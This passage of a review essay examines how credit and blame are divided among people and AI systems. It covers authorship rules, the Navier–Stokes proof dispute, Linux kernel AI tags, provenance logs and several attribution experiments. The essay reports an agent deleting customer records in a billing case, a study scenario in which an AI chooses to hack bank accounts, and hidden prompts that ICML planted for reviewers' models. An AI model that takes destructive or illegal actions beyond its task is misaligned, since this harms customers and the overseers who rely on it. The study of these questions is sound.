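Under ICMJE's criteria, all three have to make sure that someone investigates the error and corrects the paper. A CRediT statement would lead a reader quickly to the junior researcher, who is listed under "data curation". Under Habgood-Coote's scheme, the junior researcher would answer for the data and the head of the laboratory, as guarantor, for the whole paper.

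None of these determines how to divide the blame. Perhaps the head of the laboratory allowed one afternoon for a week's work. CRediT would record that the head supervised the project but not how well, whereas the person who handled the data is easy to find. A list of tasks on its own could therefore help make the junior researcher a moral crumple zone, blamed for a failure they had little control over. Naming a guarantor partly corrects for this, because someone senior also has to answer for the work.

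In practice, research teams seem to take responsibility for retractions together. K. Brad Wray and Line Edslev Andersen, whose work Habgood-Coote cites, surveyed retractions from the journal *Science* and found that most of the notices were signed by every author, in cases of fraud as well as honest mistakes. This fits ICMJE's idea that every author is accountable for the whole paper. But a notice that everyone has signed may not show who was at fault, and innocent co-authors have an interest in readers knowing.

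### When an AI system does some of the work

ICMJE tells journals not to accept chatbots as authors, because chatbots can't be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. The human authors remain responsible for everything they submit. They have to disclose how they used AI, in the acknowledgements if it helped with the writing and in the methods section if it collected or analysed data. ICMJE expanded this guidance in January 2026 into a separate section on AI in publishing, with parts for authors, reviewers and editors (ICMJE, 2026).

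That settles who is accountable, but a person can accept responsibility for a proof or a paragraph without understanding it. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) argues that contributors need "authorial warrant", meaning that they can understand, justify and defend the claims in their own part of the paper. Directing an AI system and approving its final draft is not enough. The hurried reviewer in the billing case lacked this warrant when giving approval.

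*Artificial Organisations* (2026) has an unusually frank contributor statement, which appears at the front of the paper instead of at the end, as is usual. The paper describes an AI system, and that system drafted the text from its own source code and the authors' notes. The authors say this took about 500 separate composition projects, in which people corrected errors and decided which ideas mattered. No human wrote the text sentence by sentence, but the authors regard the framing and the judgments as their own.

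*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) proposes a standard format for disclosing what kinds of work AI did, such as suggesting hypotheses or generating code, and which person is responsible for verifying each contribution. Naming the person responsible seems the most valuable part, because a person could receive CRediT credit for "software" whether they had written the code, checked it or merely asked for it.

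Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, offer the most detailed scheme, which is for mathematical research. They ask who formulated the problem, how AI helped solve it, who verified the answer and who made it understandable, with a separate scale for each question. For example, the scale for verifying the reasoning goes from no complete check, to checks by the authors, to checks by an independent expert, to formal verification in a program such as Lean, which checks every step of a proof.

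Keeping these questions separate prevents some common confusions. If an AI system supplies the key step in a proof and a mathematician checks it, the mathematician has verified the step but did not originate it. If a person writes a proof that depends on one unchecked AI-generated step, nobody has verified the theorem, even if the person checked everything else carefully.

Tian and Narayanan advise against dividing a result into percentages, such as 70% human and 30% AI. Measuring time spent, length of text, number of steps or originality would give different percentages. The contributions also depend on each other, as when a person simplifies a problem, an AI system proves a step that the simplification made possible, and the person uses that step to finish the proof. Anyone dividing blame between a person and an agent would face the same problems.

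### An identifier that leads to a person

An AI system can also enter the scientific record unnoticed. In Project Rachel, researchers created an AI identity that published more than a dozen papers and received citations and an invitation to review for a journal. Two of the researchers have since proposed a register of AI contributors and built a prototype (Vidal and Monperrus, *AICID*, 2026).

A registry of AI contributors would work like ORCID, the system that gives human researchers a permanent number linked to their publications. Each AI contributor would have its own number and a public record of the model, its version and the person operating it. To register an AI system, a person would have to log in with their own ORCID. If a paper turned out to contain fabricated data, anyone could look up the AI contributor and find the operator. Journals could also use the numbers to enforce their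 own rules, such as rejecting AI-authored papers or labeling them.

The proposal's obvious weakness is that someone who wants to pass off an AI system as a human won't register it. Vidal and Monperrus mention an AI-generated article that appeared under a real researcher's name without the researcher's knowledge, and whoever did that is unlikely to have registered the system. The proposal would work better for honest researchers who currently have no standard way to disclose what they are doing.

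Vidal and Monperrus describe the linked operator as the responsible party. This is reasonable for accountability, since someone has to reply when a reader finds an error. But the operator isn't necessarily to blame, because the fault may lie in the model, and the operator may have had no practical way to detect it. The record would at least identify the model, so an investigator could also ask its developer.

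### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. One of these was whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds in the fluid growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, gives a proof that this can happen if a smooth force acts on the fluid from outside. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof some 88 hours after the effort began, and formal verification in Lean took another 17 hours.

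Tian and Narayanan's scheme describes this division of work well. People chose the problem, a large system of agents solved it, and Lean verified the answer. Tian and Narayanan deliberately left out the question of who deserves credit, and people immediately began to argue about it.

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had been collaborating privately on closely related questions. On 15 August they proved that a similar breakdown occurs in the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. They used AI models heavily, including OpenAI's coding tool Codex. Buckmaster credits Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa with the underlying approach, which uses an external force.

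Buckmaster suspected that OpenAI had chosen the same approach after hearing about this work, since hardly anyone else was pursuing it. He also asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the drafts he and Alpöge had put into Codex, and says he got no answer. But he has said that he doesn't know whether OpenAI used the data and that he isn't accusing anyone.

OpenAI agrees that rumours prompted the effort, which began on 1 September. It says that it gave different groups of agents every version of the problem, with and without the external force, and that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before the pair released it. At first it also said it could not rule out that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. The next day, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar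 Prize*, the company said that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system. Those two months include the August breakthrough, but the project had been going for most of a year.

They also disagree about how similar the proofs are. OpenAI says the proofs differ significantly and that for the Euler equations even the results differ, because its version needs no external force. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, Buckmaster disputes that the approaches were different. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) says the proof follows a strategy closely related to one suggested by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, whom OpenAI's paper cites.

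The two sides tried to negotiate before the announcement. Buckmaster says OpenAI proposed either publishing its result the day after the pair published theirs or having Buckmaster alone write up the Navier–Stokes proof and acknowledge that OpenAI's model had found it. He says Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, twice said he wanted Alpöge removed as an author. When Buckmaster threatened to go public, the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?"

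Bubeck has apologised for that remark but denies trying to take Alpöge's name off Alpöge's own work. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, he says he told Buckmaster that things would be simpler if Alpöge did not work for Anthropic, because he thought it inappropriate for a competitor's employee to be an author of OpenAI's proof. So part of the disagreement may be about which paper they were discussing.

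OpenAI's offer to Buckmaster shows why Habgood-Coote wants to separate the roles. It would have made Buckmaster the writer of a proof that he had not produced and, at the time, had not seen. Readers would probably have treated him as its guarantor too. The paper instead lists OpenAI as its author. Lean can verify the proof, but not whether the paper gives earlier mathematicians the credit they deserve.

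### Who could decide?

No one has the authority to settle all of this. Under ICMJE's approach, which is meant for medical journals, the institution where the work took place would investigate. Here, either OpenAI would investigate itself or New York University would investigate a company over which it has no power.

The Clay Mathematics Institute can decide who gets the prize, but only once mathematicians have generally accepted the solution and at least two years have passed since a suitable refereed outlet published it, according to its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022). OpenAI says it won't claim the prize, but the rules don't require anyone to apply. The institute considers only published solutions, not ones sent to it directly.

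If a solution depended crucially on insights that others had already published, the institute can recognise those people in the prize citation or recommend that they share the award. This rule seems to fit Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa better than Buckmaster and Alpöge, whose work was still unpublished when OpenAI's agents finished. If the institute can't settle who deserves credit, it may give no prize. It doesn't have to explain its decision, and it normally keeps its deliberations private for 50 years. Writers Guild arbiters are also secretive, but they have to write down their reasons.

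Even a decision about the prize might not establish whether the pair's drafts influenced OpenAI's model. The Writers Guild avoids this kind of question by presuming that a writer saw an earlier draft if their own is significantly similar to it. Mathematicians have no such rule, and it would be harsh because they often reach the same result independently.

Live Science reported that Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that researchers may stop sharing promising ideas if a rumour can set off a huge AI effort to solve a problem first. TNW noted in September that no independent process had tested either side's account. It said it would help to know which OpenAI products and plans the pair had used, whether their data was eligible for training, and whether OpenAI would release its agents' logs.

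## Can records of the work show who contributed what?

A provenance log records which person or system produced or changed each part of a work, and when. The agent logs that might have helped to settle the Navier–Stokes dispute are one example. Programmers have kept such logs for decades, and their records are probably the most complete of any profession.

### What a software history contains

Most programmers store their work in a version-control system, usually Git, which saves each change as a commit. A commit stores the state of the files, a link to the commit before it and a message explaining the change. It also gives names and dates for the author, who wrote the change, and the committer, who added it to the project. Git calculates the commit's ID from all of this, so altering an old commit changes its ID and the ID of every commit that follows.

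Git's "blame" command lists who last changed each line of a file, which is a poor guide to who is at fault. If one programmer writes a faulty line and another later corrects its indentation, the command shows the second programmer's name. An investigator can find the first programmer by searching earlier commits, but nothing in a commit shows whether its author typed the line, copied it or accepted it from an AI agent.

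People who contribute to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, must also add a "Signed-off-by" line. With it they certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, which states that they wrote the change or otherwise have the right to submit it under the project's licence. Maintainers, the developers in charge of particular parts of the kernel, add their own sign-offs as they pass the change along. The certificate doesn't guarantee that the code works.

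Here is an invented commit in the format Linux used in the summer of 2026. The "Assisted-by" line is the sample entry from the kernel's instructions.

| Entry | What it records |
|---|---|
| Author: Ana Ruiz | Who wrote the change, by her own account |
| Committer: Tom Berg | Who added it to the project |
| usb: fix crash when a hub is unplugged | What the change is for |
| Assisted-by: LLM coccinelle sparse | A large language model helped, and so did two code-analysis tools |
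| Signed-off-by: Ana Ruiz | She certifies that she may contribute the code |
| Reviewed-by: Li Chen | Who reviewed the change and found it acceptable |
| Signed-off-by: Tom Berg | Which maintainer passed it on |
| 1 file changed, 12 insertions, 5 deletions | How much changed |

### How Linux marked AI assistance, and why it stopped

The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding sign-offs, because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The person submitting the code must review everything the AI generated, check the licensing, sign off and take full responsibility. An AI assistant that finds a bug must state whether it failed to build or test its fix, and it must never send anything to the maintainers itself.

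These rules came out of a 2025 maintainers' meeting, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The rule that a human takes responsibility hasn't changed since, but the rule on tagging AI help lasted less than a year.

At first the tag named the agent and the version of the model. In July 2026, Christian Brauner (2026) proposed replacing both with "LLM", arguing that the names gave software companies free advertising and were of little use to maintainers. The kernel project adopted the change. The drawback is that if a particular model turns out to make a particular mistake, the new tags won't help maintainers find other code it worked on.

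Kernel developers spent much of that month arguing on their mailing list about whether the tag was useful. David Hildenbrand (2026) wrote that without the tag he couldn't tell whether somebody had used AI, and even with it he couldn't tell how. Another developer listed several degrees of help, from having a model write an entire patch at once to using it to track down a bug and then writing the fix by hand. It was unclear which of these required a tag. Konstantin Ryabitsev (2026) suggested adding the model's roles, as in "LLM [design, codegen, tests]". This is close to what CRediT does for researchers, and it would have addressed much of Hildenbrand's complaint.

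It would not have made anyone use the tag. As one participant pointed out, a contributor can deny having used AI. Even when a patch shows every sign of AI use, there is no definite proof. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, defended the tag in July as already useful for many patches in his parts of the kernel, but by October he supported removing it.

Sasha Levin, who had written the original instructions, proposed removing the tag. According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), about 10% of the 18,533 commits to a forthcoming version carried the tag, although developers believed AI use was much more common. Many contributors didn't know about the rule, and others left the tag out on purpose. The current instructions no longer mention it. Maintainers still want to know how people produced a patch, but would rather read this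 in the cover letter (the message that introduces a set of patches) than in the permanent history.

LPAR's blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026) objects that when serious defects appear, it will be hard to tell whether AI-generated code caused them. That is a real loss, but a tag that most AI users left out couldn't have answered the question either. It might even have misled investigators into blaming AI only for the mistakes of contributors who disclosed using it.

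Torvalds thinks developers should understand what they are doing, whatever tools they use. This view works well for accountability, since the person who signed off must answer for the code anyway. It helps less in finding out how a mistake happened, particularly now that AI also checks the code. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, reports that the project has introduced a review bot called Sashiko and runs several advanced models on each patch. If Sashiko and a human reviewer both miss a bug, the "Reviewed-by" line will contain only the human's name.

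### Ideas that take shape with an agent

The Linux contributors who left out the tag presumably knew that they had used AI. In *Nobody Did This*, Imteyaz, Rifat and colleagues (2026) worry about cases where there was never a clear answer about who contributed what. In what they call contribution dissolution, agents reshape people's ideas while the ideas are still forming, until it is unclear whose contribution is whose, what is original and who is accountable.

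Suppose one of three colleagues asks an agent to tidy the notes from their meeting. The agent moves Maria's passing remark to the top, combines it with Ben's objection and presents the result as a plan. A log could preserve the original notes, the request and the tidied version, but it couldn't show which colleague proposed the plan, because none of them did.

Imteyaz and colleagues contrast this kind of documentation with what they call witnessed contribution. People who work together normally see each other make suggestions, and can challenge them on the spot and hold each other accountable for them. If a colleague sends a page that an agent has rewritten, readers can't tell whether the colleague could defend it or would just pass their questions to the agent.

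They planned an exercise to demonstrate this at a conference workshop in October 2026. Groups of four or five people would get a final report, several drafts and a log of every interaction with the agents. They would have 30 minutes to work out:

- who had the original idea for the report's central framing
- whose position won when two collaborators disagreed
- which contributions survived the agent's rewriting and which disappeared
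- who should be accountable if the central claim turns out to be wrong.

The organisers predicted, but had not yet shown, that the log would give no definitive answers. They planned to construct the materials themselves, so the exercise could illustrate their argument but couldn't show how often real logs fail. The question about accountability differs from the others because no log alone could answer it. The answer depends on what the team had agreed, or on a rule such as ICMJE's, which makes every author accountable.

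Human teams had trouble establishing who contributed what long before AI. Two people can talk over lunch and honestly disagree a week later about who had the idea. The Writers Guild deals with this by considering only written material. A conversation with an agent leaves a transcript, so in one respect an agentic workflow is easier to reconstruct. But a transcript can't show what somebody had in mind before they typed, or whether they would have reached the same idea without the agent.

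The workshop proposal asserts its authors' full authorship and says they chose the themes without AI but used Claude and Grammarly to refine the language and streamline the structure. It also warns that an agent's tidying can restructure an argument and redistribute the credit for it. Readers have to take the authors' word that this didn't happen in the proposal itself.

*Exploring Industry Practices and Perspectives on AI Attribution in Co-Creative Use Cases* (He and Do, 2025) reports interviews with 12 people who build AI products at a large multinational company. They too found it hard to keep track of contributions when several people and an AI system edited the same material, or when the material came from another company's program. They also didn't know how to weigh the contributions. One described working out how the ideas fitted together and having AI put them into words, so the AI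 wrote all of the text but didn't supply the thoughts. Another had asked AI for a chart, then for labels and then for a closer view, and wondered whether the result counted as entirely AI-generated.

Two of the interviewees had designed data-entry tools that colour the cells an AI system has filled in. The colour disappears once a user has reviewed or revised the cell. This shows people which entries still need checking, but it also makes the checker the most visible person if an approved entry turns out to be wrong.

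### What people remember and what they notice

When a log is incomplete, an investigator can ask the people involved. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka et al., 2025) tested whether people could later identify which of their ideas and texts they had produced with AI. Participants came up with ideas and then elaborated on them in writing, with a chatbot's help for both steps, one or neither.

Participants recalled most accurately when they had worked entirely without AI, less accurately when they had used AI for both steps, and least accurately when they had used it for only one of the two, as many people do in practice. They were less confident in their answers when AI had been involved, but their confidence still exceeded their accuracy.

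Participants who had forgotten where an idea came from tended to guess that it was their own, but they tended to attribute text to AI when they had forgotten its source. Someone who made the same mistake about ideas in a contributor statement would unintentionally claim too much credit for them.

People can also miss the AI's influence while it is happening. Ye describes a study by Kim and colleagues (2026) that broke users' goals into smaller requirements and traced how the user and the AI influenced each one during the conversation. The findings suggest that AI has little influence on the overall direction but more on detailed requirements and small decisions, and that users don't always recognise this influence.

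In the billing case, the engineer set the direction by asking for a repair. The loss was caused by a smaller decision about whether to delete, correct or hide the faulty records.

Imteyaz and colleagues cite the memory experiment as a reason to doubt documentation. It is a good reason to doubt disclosures that people write from memory months later, but it seems to me a weaker reason to doubt logs. Software can record the agent's choice to delete the records as it happens, even if the engineer never notices.

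### The cost of admitting to AI help

A log is less useful if people avoid creating one. Ye discusses interviews that Xiao and colleagues (2026) conducted with managers, editors and front-line journalists in Chinese newsrooms. The journalists used AI widely to draft, summarise, translate and edit, but mostly in private. They were often reluctant to tell colleagues, who might think them lazy or careless about editorial standards.

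Ye calls this a "dark forest of effort", in which people hide how they work and see only the finished work of others. As a result, nobody learns which uses of AI improve the work and which leave AI to make decisions that an editor should make. If a mistake gets into print, the newsroom may not know that AI was involved, let alone what it did.

People can be reluctant to credit AI even when very little is at stake. He and Do cite an experiment by Draxler and colleagues in which people claimed authorship of AI-generated postcards that they didn't feel they owned. Some saw the AI as just a tool, while others worried that the recipient wouldn't value a card that AI had helped to write.

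Automatic logging doesn't rely on people to report their work honestly, but Ye points out that managers can use detailed logs for surveillance, or treat them as evidence that somebody did less "real" work. Employees who expect this have a reason to do the work in a private account and paste in the result. The company's log would then contain a page of text that appeared all at once under the employee's name.

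### Judgments that somebody has to own

One of Ye's three proposals is that disclosures should describe what the AI did, not just state that somebody used it. Correcting grammar, suggesting alternatives, checking a claim and recommending a decision affect a piece of work very differently.

*A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (Xexéo, 2026) proposes detailed labels for how a text was produced, which writers can apply to a whole document or a single paragraph. The basic labels cover form, generation and evaluation, and a longer version adds intent, control and traceability. Separate labels are useful because these qualities don't always go together. For example, a person may have thoroughly checked a paragraph that an AI system generated, while nobody has properly checked another paragraph that has a complete record of its prompts.

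Ye also proposes "judgment ownership checkpoints". An institution would decide in advance which judgments a person must be able to explain, endorse, defend and, if necessary, correct. In journalism, these might include how to frame the facts and interpret sources. The institution would not need a record of every prompt.

Peer review shows why this might be better than looking for signs of AI. In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had two sets of rules for reviewers. One banned language models. The other let reviewers use a model to help understand a paper or polish their wording, but limited how much of the critical assessment they could hand over. ICML reported using hidden prompts, which are instructions meant for a model, not a human reader, to catch reviewers who broke the ban. It then rejected hundreds of submissions outright over apparent violations.

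Ye objects that detecting a model's use in a review doesn't reveal which parts the reviewer delegated, or whether they could defend them. Ye would accept a reviewer taking a criticism from a model, checking it against the paper and coming to agree with it. But another reviewer might submit a score that they can't explain.

The objection is stronger against some uses of detection than others. Detection can establish that a reviewer under the strict rules used a model, which breaks those rules however good the review is. Under the permissive rules, the same evidence would prove very little. ICML would have to ask the reviewer to explain the criticism, which is roughly what a checkpoint would require. Ye suggests placing checkpoints where the reviewer assesses a paper's novelty, identifies its weaknesses and makes the final recommendation.

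The remaining proposal is to protect people who disclose AI help. Institutions would agree on which uses are acceptable, let people report AI help without immediate punishment, and have a procedure for challenging and correcting the work. Some disclosures would still need to have consequences. If a reviewer admits that a model chose the score, the conference has to do something about the score. But it could ask for a new review before considering a penalty, which would give future reviewers less reason to lie about using a model.

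Ye offers these ideas for discussion and has not tested them. An institution could easily turn the checkpoints into another formality. The reviewer in the billing case already faced a kind of checkpoint 200 times a day. Asking that person to declare "I understand this command" before each approval would have made them easier to blame without giving them more time to understand it.

### What a log could settle in the billing case

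If the billing company had kept a good log, an investigator could establish who gave the agent its task and in what words, who granted the standing permission, what command the agent ran and who approved it. Each of these events happened at a particular time, so software can record them, and recording them doesn't require knowing what anybody was thinking. The log could also include how long the reviewer had the command open before approving it.

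The log couldn't show whether the reviewer understood the command, whether the manager should have foreseen a deletion, or whether a more careful engineer would have worded the request differently. The investigator would have to question the people involved and compare their actions with what was reasonable. The log also wouldn't contain anyone's percentage of the fault, though some researchers try to calculate shares of a harm from such records.

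An investigator's conclusions also depend heavily on how much of the day the log covers. An investigator who saw only the one approval, opened and accepted within seconds, might conclude that the reviewer was careless. After seeing the whole day's queue, the investigator would ask who set the workload, but somebody probably set it in a staffing meeting or an email, which an agent's log wouldn't include.

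One interviewee in He and Do's study imagined companies using such records in court to "point the finger at who was responsible and clear yourself of wrongdoing". The billing company would have designed the log, and would also have the most to lose if the log included the queue.

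## Do people give credit and blame by the same rule?

Suppose the billing company's agent had fixed the fault perfectly and saved a customer $100,000. Few people would praise the reviewer for spending two minutes approving the command, yet the reviewer is an obvious person to blame after approving a deletion just as quickly.

In *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (2023), Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argue that AI makes this kind of imbalance common. They start from the traditional idea that a person has to put in some effort, show some talent or make some sacrifice to deserve credit for a good result. Recklessness or negligence is enough to deserve blame for a bad one, even if the person never intended any harm.

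An AI system reduces the effort and skill a task takes, so it reduces the credit its user can earn, but it doesn't reduce the harm a careless user can do. A student who submits a chatbot's essay deserves little credit even if the essay is good. A journalist who publishes a chatbot's false story without checking it may deserve a lot of blame, despite having put in no more work than the student.

Porsdam Mann and colleagues expect this to produce "achievement gaps", in which work turns out well but nobody can claim it as an achievement. People who used to write reports or recommend decisions may end up supervising the systems that do so. They would have fewer chances to distinguish themselves but could still justly be held responsible for mistakes.

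### One rule or two?

The argument shows that carelessness is enough to deserve blame, but a careless user may not deserve all of it, since the developer or the manager may have been careless too.

A more serious reply is that credit and blame follow a single rule, under which people get what their own conduct deserves. The careless user did little good work and took too little care, so earns little credit and plenty of blame. A careful user would deserve less blame, and also more credit, because it takes skill to read a command and realise that it will delete the wrong records. On this view, AI hasn't changed the rule, but it has moved much of the skilled work from producing things to checking them.

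A single rule can also take earlier conduct into account, as we do when we blame the driver with epilepsy for choosing to drive. Likewise, an engineer who spent a month writing tests for an agent could claim some credit for a repair the agent makes overnight.

This seems right as an account of what people deserve, but employers can't easily see good checking. If the reviewer rejects the command, no customer loses records, and nobody else may learn that $100,000 was at stake. If the reviewer misses it, the customer complains. A reviewer with 200 commands to check also has little chance to do the careful work that would earn credit. So even if the same moral rule covers credit and blame, a workplace can easily blame reviewers for their mistakes without crediting their good work.

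### Robin's blog post

*Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people actually judge this way. Each of 1,802 participants in four countries read one of six versions of a short story about someone called Robin, who skims a blog post and publishes it. Robin either wrote the post without AI, generated it with a standard language model such as ChatGPT, or used a personalised model further trained on Robin's earlier writing. The post then either helped many people or harmed them with disinformation. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100.

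The researchers preregistered the study, publishing their predictions before collecting the data. They expected Robin to get more credit with the personalised model than with the standard one, but about the same blame. The table gives the differences in points, with "ns" for those that were not statistically significant.

| Country | Credit: standard model compared with no AI | Credit: personalised compared with standard | Blame: standard model compared with no AI | Blame: personalised compared with standard |
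|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −18.5 | +14.3 | +11.4 | +1.8 (ns) |
| United States | −24.7 | +17.6 | +5.5 (ns) | −2.7 (ns) |
| China | −11.8 | +5.1 (ns) | −3.1 (ns) | +5.3 |
| Singapore | No data | +17.6 | No data | +3.7 (ns) |

A programming error spoiled the results for the Singapore groups who read about Robin working without AI. The Chinese difference in blame was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for participants' experience of AI and attitudes to it.

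Psychologists often measure such differences in standard deviations, which account for how much people's answers vary. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Using the standard model instead of no AI lowered Robin's credit by 0.59 standard deviations in China, 0.74 in the United Kingdom and 0.96 in the United States.

Participants gave Robin about as much credit for using the personalised model as for writing the post without AI. Robin did no more work on this post than with ChatGPT, so participants seem to have given credit for Robin's earlier writing. One said that if the AI had learned from Robin's work, Robin could "take a lot of credit for the output". This fits the idea that people can earn credit for earlier effort, as they can earn blame for earlier carelessness.

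Using AI didn't significantly reduce the blame in any country that had a comparison group, and British participants blamed Robin more when Robin had used it. The researchers hadn't predicted this and couldn't explain it. So British participants gave Robin less credit for a post that did good, and more blame for one that did harm, if Robin had used ChatGPT. That gives anyone in Robin's position a good reason not to mention using it, as the Chinese journalists didn't.

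In every country, participants gave Robin more blame for harm than credit for benefit. Earp and colleagues warn against relying on this comparison, because 70 points of blame may not mean the same as 70 points of credit. The better evidence for an asymmetry is that using ChatGPT rather than no AI lowered Robin's credit but not the blame.

However, Robin only skimmed the post in every version, so the experiment can't show whether people would judge a careful user with the same asymmetry.

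### How much credit does the AI get?

If people get less credit when they use AI, one might expect the AI to get that credit instead. He, Houde and Weisz (*Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, 2025) surveyed 155 employees of a large technology company. About half imagined writing something with an AI system, and the rest with a colleague. Participants decided how much authorship credit their partner deserved for various contributions. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −3 (the participant is the sole author) to +3 (the partner is the sole author).

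| What the partner did | Average for a colleague | Average for an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected spelling and grammar | −2.15 | −2.74 |
| Elaborated on ideas | −0.69 | −1.17 |
| Wrote half of the text | −0.16 | −0.67 |
| Wrote all of the text | 2.70 | 2.05 |

On average, participants rated a colleague who wrote half of the text as an equal author, but an AI system that did the same as a secondary author. When the AI wrote everything, participants still kept a little of the credit for themselves. The differences in the table are all moderate by the researchers' standards. The researchers found no significant difference for some other contributions, such as adding new ideas or turning the participant's notes into a coherent text.

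Some participants said the AI wouldn't have written anything without a person's prompt. Others pointed out that a person has to decide whether to publish the work and be available to answer readers' questions. One thought this decision implied "some responsibility, and thus, some credit". Porsdam Mann and colleagues would probably disagree that credit follows from responsibility, since approving a text can make someone responsible for it without requiring any skill.

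These results are compatible with the Robin experiment, where using AI lowered the human's credit. Earp and colleagues compared writing with AI to writing alone, whereas He and colleagues compared it to writing with a colleague. Together, the studies suggest that using AI reduces a person's credit, but by less than working with a human colleague does.

People may also credit an AI system more readily than they blame it. Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* describes an experiment by Louis Longin and colleagues in which 940 people judged a driver who had help from either an AI assistant or a navigation instrument without AI. Participants insisted that the AI assistants were only tools, yet held them partly responsible for what happened, which they didn't do with the ordinary instrument. They also gave the assistants more credit for good outcomes than blame for bad ones, the opposite of how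 people treated Robin.

A helpful AI system doesn't always get this recognition. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), participants saw an AI assistant catch and correct errors in a human expert's advice, but they did not trust the assistant correspondingly more. Trust isn't the same as credit, though, and participants had little information for judging the assistant, because it was always right and they never saw the basis for its corrections.

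### When nobody knows whose mistake it was

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, whose imaginary bank appeared earlier, ran four experiments with 1,801 people in total. Participants read that an audit had found a lending team responsible for a mistake, but they weren't told which member had caused it. The team was either two people or one person and an AI system. Participants then moved a slider to divide the responsibility between the two teammates.

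| Study | Whose responsibility participants rated | Paired with a person | Paired with AI | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Their own | 40.8 | 47.8 | 0.24 |
| 2, serious harm | An employee's | 51.4 | 65.6 | 0.71 |
| 2, minor harm | An employee's | 53.8 | 65.0 | 0.60 |
| 3 | Their own | 48.5 | 58.9 | 0.52 |
| 4 | An employee's | 55.1 | 64.1 | 0.40 |
| 4 | Their own | 45.3 | 55.6 | 0.46 |

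In every case, the person's share was 7 to 14 points larger when their teammate was an AI system. But in the first study, people working with AI still gave themselves slightly less than half of the responsibility.

Nyilasy and colleagues think people hold the human more responsible because they see the AI as less free to choose what it does. In the second study, this difference in perceived autonomy statistically accounted for about 44% of the effect. Feeling threatened by AI at work did not explain the effect in the third study, and how much of a mind participants thought the AI had did not explain it in the fourth.

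The researchers did not preregister these studies, and every scenario involved bank loans. On the slider, participants could take responsibility away from the AI only by giving it to the person, even if they would rather have blamed the bank. The word "responsible" can also mean either being at fault or having to answer for the mistake. Some participants may have thought that nobody on the team was at fault but that a person would have to answer to the rejected applicants. Their ratings would then reflect a reasonable view about accountability rather than unfair blame.

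These results are similar to what He and colleagues found for credit. A person working with AI gets more of the credit for a good text, and more of the responsibility for a bad loan, than a person working with a human colleague. In this comparison, people seem to apply the same rule to credit and blame, because they give an AI teammate a smaller share of both than they give a human one. The asymmetry that Porsdam Mann and colleagues describe appears when working with AI is compared with working alone.

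### When the AI decides to rob a bank

People judge an AI more harshly when they know it chose to do something wrong. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told participants in Britain and the United States about an AI system that made money by hacking into bank accounts. One experiment, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided for itself. Participants rated the user and the AI separately, from 0 to 100, so they could blame one more without blaming the other less.

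| Who decided what | User as cause | AI as cause | Blame for user | Blame for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| The user told it to make money, and it chose hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

People's judgments shifted sharply towards the AI once it had chosen the illegal method. Letting it choose the goal as well made no significant difference to how far people saw it as a cause. Responsibility here seems to depend on who decided to commit the crime. It doesn't move steadily from people to machines as the machines get more autonomy.

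Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that an AI system asked a person to make money and the person chose to hack the accounts. Participants blamed a person more than an AI system in either role. They gave the person who hacked the accounts 94 points of blame, compared with 74 for an AI that had done the same. They gave the AI that made the innocent request 26 points, compared with 50 for a human user who had made it.

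The description of the AI also affected how people judged its user. In another experiment, the researchers split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user made the same innocent request, but the user's blame fell from 50 to 28. Adding a developer who had skipped security tests also lowered the ratings of the user, even though the user in this version had also left the AI unsupervised. The ratings of the AI barely changed when the developer was added. These participants judged the user as if sharing responsibility reduced a person's portion of it, though Zimmerman may be right that it doesn't.

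### When the fault is clear

Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that participants blamed people and machines in the same way when both acted independently. In three studies, 628 participants judged accidents in driving, medicine and military operations. They gave more blame to whoever had broken a norm, whether that was a person or a machine. In the third study, they also blamed one party less when they blamed the other more.

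This even-handedness may not hold when both the human and the machine make errors. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, a larger study of cars that share control with a driver, reports responses from almost 5,000 people. When only the driver or only the car made an error, participants gave more blame to the one that made it. When both made errors, participants gave more blame to the driver.

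In two experiments described in *In the loop, out of sync* (2026), a hospital's AI system gives a patient too low a priority and the patient dies. The first, with 260 people, compared three arrangements:

- In the loop, the nurse has to authorise the AI's decision.
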